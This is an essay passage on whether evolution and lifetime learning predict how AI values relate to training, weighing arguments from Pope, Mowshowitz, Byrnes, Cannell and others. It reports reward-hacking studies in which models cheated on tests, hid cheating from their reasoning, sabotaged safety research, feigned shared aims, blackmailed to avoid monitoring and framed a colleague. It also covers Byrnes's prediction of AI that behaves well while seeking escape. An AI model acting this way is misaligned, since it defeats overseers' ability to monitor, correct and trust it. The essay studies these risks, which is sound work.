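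Pope also argues that evolution could not have made our ancestors care about fitness. None of them had the concept, so they did not differ in how much they cared about it, and selection needs differences to work on. Alex Turner made a related point to Pope about learning. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, people cannot come to value something they never think about. Modern AI models do have concepts of human welfare and of what their developers want, so this particular obstacle does not apply to them.

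Finally, Pope argues that human lives supply more evidence than evolution does, because researchers can study billions of people today, whereas our species evolved only once, in conditions we know poorly. In 2022, Pope roughly estimated that human learning should get 60 percent of the weight in predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training, and evolution 4 percent. In a later note, Pope moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

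One commenter asked about a snake with human-level intelligence that grew up among people. Pope agreed that it would probably learn very different values, because its reward circuitry would be different. Nearly all humans have similar rewards, so billions of them are a less varied sample than they seem. Another commenter suggested looking at the values of other animals, which would make evolution more than a single case. Simulations also help, because researchers can run them repeatedly and inspect every gene, although the simulated agents are far simpler than any animal.

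### What the argument needs from the simulations

Pope's comparison works best if adults get most of their competence from learning rather than from their genomes. The pole-balancing networks support this, since evolution could have made them competent at birth but instead made them easy to train. The first part of Ackley and Littman's long run also supports it, because selection then mainly preserved the genes that made agents like food. Kanagawa and Doya's agents fit Pope's description perfectly, but they illustrate the comparison rather than support it, because they could inherit nothing except a reward.

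The later part of Ackley and Littman's simulation run is evidence against this optimism. Once agents inherited a tendency to approach food, selection shaped their feeding behavior directly, and learning contributed less. If plants then became poisonous, newborns would still approach them. This would be much closer to a trained system failing in a new environment, so the pessimists' comparison would be appropriate.

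Arnold and colleagues' agents are a more awkward case because they still had to learn how to move. But by the end they had inherited the tendency to approach the target, and their learning no longer used the reward. Pope could count that tendency as part of *B* and the equation would still hold, but then evolution would have installed a goal as well as a way of learning, and it would no longer be true that selection shaped values only through learning and reward.

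These results matter less for the human behavior in dispute. Using a condom or training as a surgeon depends on concepts that people have to learn, and Turner's argument about the genome makes it unlikely that genes specify such choices directly. Pope's description therefore seems mostly right about contraception and careers, even if it is wrong about burrowing mice. Whether it fits the wish to have children is harder to judge, because that wish may be learned or may come from an inborn response to infants that needs little learning.

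Pope's argument needs selection to have favored rewards over behaviors only in the development of the human values that pessimists cite. But even fully establishing this would just remove the human case as a warning. Optimism also requires evidence that learners come to value roughly what their training encourages, and the simulations barely tested this.

### Why the details might not be reassuring

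Pope looks for that evidence in ordinary lives. People's values have a lot in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably does not want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that giving this person enormous power would change that.

Pope does not claim that people value reward itself. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved. That refusal would be a problem for a designer who had chosen the reward to control what the person wanted. The claim about power is also hard to check. Pope concedes that many people would harm themselves by reckless self-modification if they could.

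In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether the comparison is reassuring. He notes that if learning determines values, the outcome depends on the training data, the training conditions and the learner's abilities at the time. Developers will keep changing all of these as they build more capable systems. Pope answers that a system's values could hardly come from anywhere else.

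Both are right. Developers can influence and study values that depend on training, which no one could do in the ancestral environment. But that influence is useful only if they know what effect each change has. Mowshowitz's reply succeeds against the argument that AI will probably share our values because evolution is a poor comparison.

They also disagree about whether evolution provides any evidence. Pope's 2023 essay is mainly about Soares's "sharp left turn". Pope thinks culture explains the sudden jump in human abilities. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn passes to the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than selection does. AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump.

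Mowshowitz replies with a counterfactual. If civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously maximized their genetic fitness, we would surely find that reassuring about AI, so what we actually observe must be worrying to some degree. Bayes's rule shows how much. Let *D* be the fact that humans diverged from fitness, and *G* the hypothesis that powerful training processes generally produce minds with other goals. Then

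$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(\text{not }G\mid D)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid \text{not }G)}$$

Suppose *G* has even odds of being true and would make human divergence certain. If the two-stage process made divergence 95 percent likely even without *G*, observing divergence would raise the probability of *G* only from 50 to 51 percent. If divergence were 50 percent likely without *G*, the probability would rise to 67 percent. Pope's title, which says that evolution provides "no evidence", is therefore too strong unless divergence was certain even without *G*. But the evidence is weak if Pope is right about the mechanism.

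### The problem of choosing a reward

Steven Byrnes also prefers the comparison with lifetime learning, and Pope credits him in his first essay with making the case in more detail. But Byrnes draws a much less hopeful conclusion. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would reliably give a powerful AI good values.

Most rewards in AI research depend only on what a system visibly does or on the resulting state of the world, so a penalty for lying and stealing works as a penalty for getting caught. Each time a system breaks a rule undetected and benefits, it learns that breaking rules unobserved is worthwhile. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable system to behave well while it looks for an opportunity to escape control.

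Many people would refuse to hurt a stranger even if nobody would ever know, which shows that a better reward is possible. Byrnes suggests that human rewards depend partly on thoughts. Imagining a friend's approval gives a person a little of the pleasure of receiving it. This may happen thousands of times a day, and it lets people feel proud or ashamed when alone.

Fear of spiders is a simpler example. Genes can build a circuit that makes the sight of a large spider unpleasant. If the unpleasantness stopped whenever the spider was out of sight, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain also learns to trigger the unpleasant signal when someone believes a spider is nearby but can't see it. Kanagawa and Doya's prey could escape their fear by turning around, because their reward depended only on what they saw.

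Rewarding an AI for its thoughts is also risky because the AI may learn to change only the thoughts that developers can read. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, terms related to cheating on the scoring became 61 percent less common, while the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. The model need not have been hiding anything on purpose, since training made it less likely to write about cheating without making cheating less rewarding.

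Byrnes's reply refutes the idea that Pope's comparison solves the problem. If evolution resembles a designer, developers have to do the designer's job, and evolution's results show how easily a plausible reward can go wrong. His prediction of deceptive AI is less certain. It applies to systems that learn much as brains do, and he extends it to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

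### Easy targets and hard ones

In the comments on Pope's first essay, the AI researcher Nora Belrose offered a more optimistic interpretation of the rewards. Sex, food, love and revenge bring frequent feedback during life, so a learner can easily come to pursue them reliably. Feedback on fitness is sparse, and much of it comes after death. Belrose concludes that evolution used goals that are easy to teach, and that aligning an AI should therefore be easy too. Robson and Robalino's model supports the first of these conclusions.

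Wei Dai, another commenter, thinks the lesson is that evolution was limited to targets that were easy enough to instill and good enough for fitness, at least until pornography, birth control and processed food arrived. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts, and a failed attempt was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

The strongest reply to Belrose is that success with targets chosen because they are easy does not show that a designer can succeed with a target that matters for other reasons. Developers can sometimes choose an easier target, such as a system that only translates documents. They can't do so if they want an AI to make long-term decisions for people, because feedback on such decisions comes late and may come only once.

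Dai also mentions people who care about sparse, distant goals, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is concerned about the very long-term future. Belrose answers that such goals came from thousands of years of culture, and that developers could teach them by training AI to imitate human thinking. This explains how a learner might acquire a distant goal, but it gives up some of the original argument, since the goal no longer comes from frequent reward.

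Pope suggested that people usually value things they can easily form concepts of, which should make those values easier to teach. Dai replies that many people also value doing what is right, although even philosophers disagree about what that means. Developers who gave an AI feedback on moral questions could not easily check which concept it had learned. The objection is sound, but it also applies to people, and parents raise decent children without settling moral philosophy. The difficulty is therefore greatest for an AI that would act on its moral conclusions with far more power than any person has.

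### Whether evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that human evolution was a success of alignment rather than a failure, as measured by the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. In a disastrous failure, a species would become intelligent, lose interest in reproduction and die out. If this happened often, we might expect to find ruins of cities built by earlier species, such as dinosaurs.

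Cannell thinks critics such as Soares focus on a detail of the design when only the score matters. A human who thought only about fitness might have left fewer descendants than one with a mixture of drives. This is plausible because the agents in Singh and colleagues' experiments often did better with a proxy reward than with a reward for fitness itself.

The main objection in the comments is that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, not large populations. A gene that helps its carriers at everyone else's expense can therefore take over, as trunks did among Sotala's bushes, even if the population shrinks or dies out. On this view, people who could have more children and choose not to are failing in evolutionary terms, however many humans there are.

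Cannell responds that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. Selection does act at those levels, but selection between species is usually much weaker than selection within them. Human success is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a mismatch between a mind's goals and its training must lead quickly to ruin. Humans have pursued proxies of genetic fitness for hundreds of thousands of years, and their genes have spread across the world.

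However, past success does not guarantee future success. Effective contraception has been widely available for only a few generations. One commenter noted in 2023 that women worldwide were having about 2.3 children each, slightly above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, while many rich countries were below that level. The commenter expected selection to correct low fertility as groups with more children replaced the others. Developers could not count on a similar correction if a powerful AI stopped serving people's interests, because there might be no unaffected population to take over.

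The missing ruins are also weak evidence. They suggest that intelligent species have not often arisen and died out on Earth, but that may be because hardly any arose. We know of only one species that developed advanced technology, and we cannot infer from its success how many others would have succeeded.

### Learning from how genes build brains

Geoffrey Miller, who used genetic algorithms to evolve neural network designs in the early 1990s, wants alignment researchers to study how evolution aligned brains with genes. A genome is slow and cannot perceive anything, yet it builds a brain that mostly behaves in ways that spread its genes. Miller compares the genome to slow humans trying to direct a much more intelligent AI.

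Miller uses Ackley and Littman's simulation to illustrate the problem. Agents with bad evaluation networks learn to run toward predators more effectively, and selection gradually replaces them with agents whose rewards suit their needs. He describes the danger well, but he leaves out that learning alone succeeded and that feeding behavior later became inborn. Evolution did not solve the problem by perfecting the reward and leaving the rest to learning.

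Miller suggests not relying on a single master goal. Animals have separate, often conflicting motives for feeding, mating, avoiding predators and caring for young. A robot that looks after children might need different safeguards from a system that shares computing resources with people. Kanagawa and Doya's pit experiment gives some support for using separate goals, because a separate pain signal might have kept their agents out of the pits. But each additional reward is also something a designer can get wrong.

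Miller is less optimistic than Cannell about what evolution achieved. The animals alive today descend from those that succeeded, and vast numbers of others died because they learned to pursue the wrong things. Kanagawa and Doya's analysis had the same survivorship bias on a small scale, since it excluded populations that died out.

A commenter replied to Miller that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, whether an engineer would find it easy or hard, so the number of failures is little evidence of how hard alignment will be for people. The commenter is right about difficulty, but this does not weaken Miller's warning about procedure, because developers who copied evolution's methods would also need its tolerance for failure.

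### What trained language models have shown

Developers can now test directly whether choosing a reward determines what a model learns to value. Much of the recent evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Models told in a training prompt that cheating was acceptable still cheated, but did not develop the wider misconduct.

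Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to pass anyway, for example by ending the program before the tests could run. They then put it in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall, but those told during training that cheating was acceptable behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

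Both groups received reward for the same thing and ended up cheating almost all the time. The difference came from a short piece of text that changed what cheating meant in that setting, so the reward alone did not determine what else the models learned. This fits Pope's view that values depend on the whole training setup, and it shows that a small change to the setup can help. It fits less well with his expectation that training a model to act a certain way mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Ending a program early does not look much like framing a colleague, and whether a model treats the two as similar seems to depend on what it already associates with cheating.

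Jose and Stastny next tried to change that association in advance. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model came to praise cheating and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. On a combined misconduct score, the four runs with documents ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them from 0.25 to 0.36. A different set of documents, which linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, had the intended effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could create a new association but not override an old one.

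These results come from one model and one set of tasks. Jose and Stastny also report that another replication found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misconduct so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it. A model that passes the usual tests after such a remedy may still have the tendency.

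The old association between cheating and wider misconduct presumably came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of mostly human text. Stories and news reports often describe people who cheat as dishonest in other ways. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model already has human concepts and can imitate many kinds of people. A human infant has no comparable concepts when it first tastes sugar, and Kanagawa and Doya's simulated newborns began with random connections.

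This difference affects both uses of the human case. A language model can represent what its developers want before they reward it for anything. But a reward can strengthen an unwanted concept the model already has, such as the concept of an untrustworthy cheat.

The closest parallel among the simulations is Ackley and Littman's late population, whose inborn behavior hid faults in the inherited reward. Decent behavior copied from human text might hide a badly chosen reward in the same way. If so, the fault would become more visible as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which is also when Byrnes expects his warning to apply to language models.
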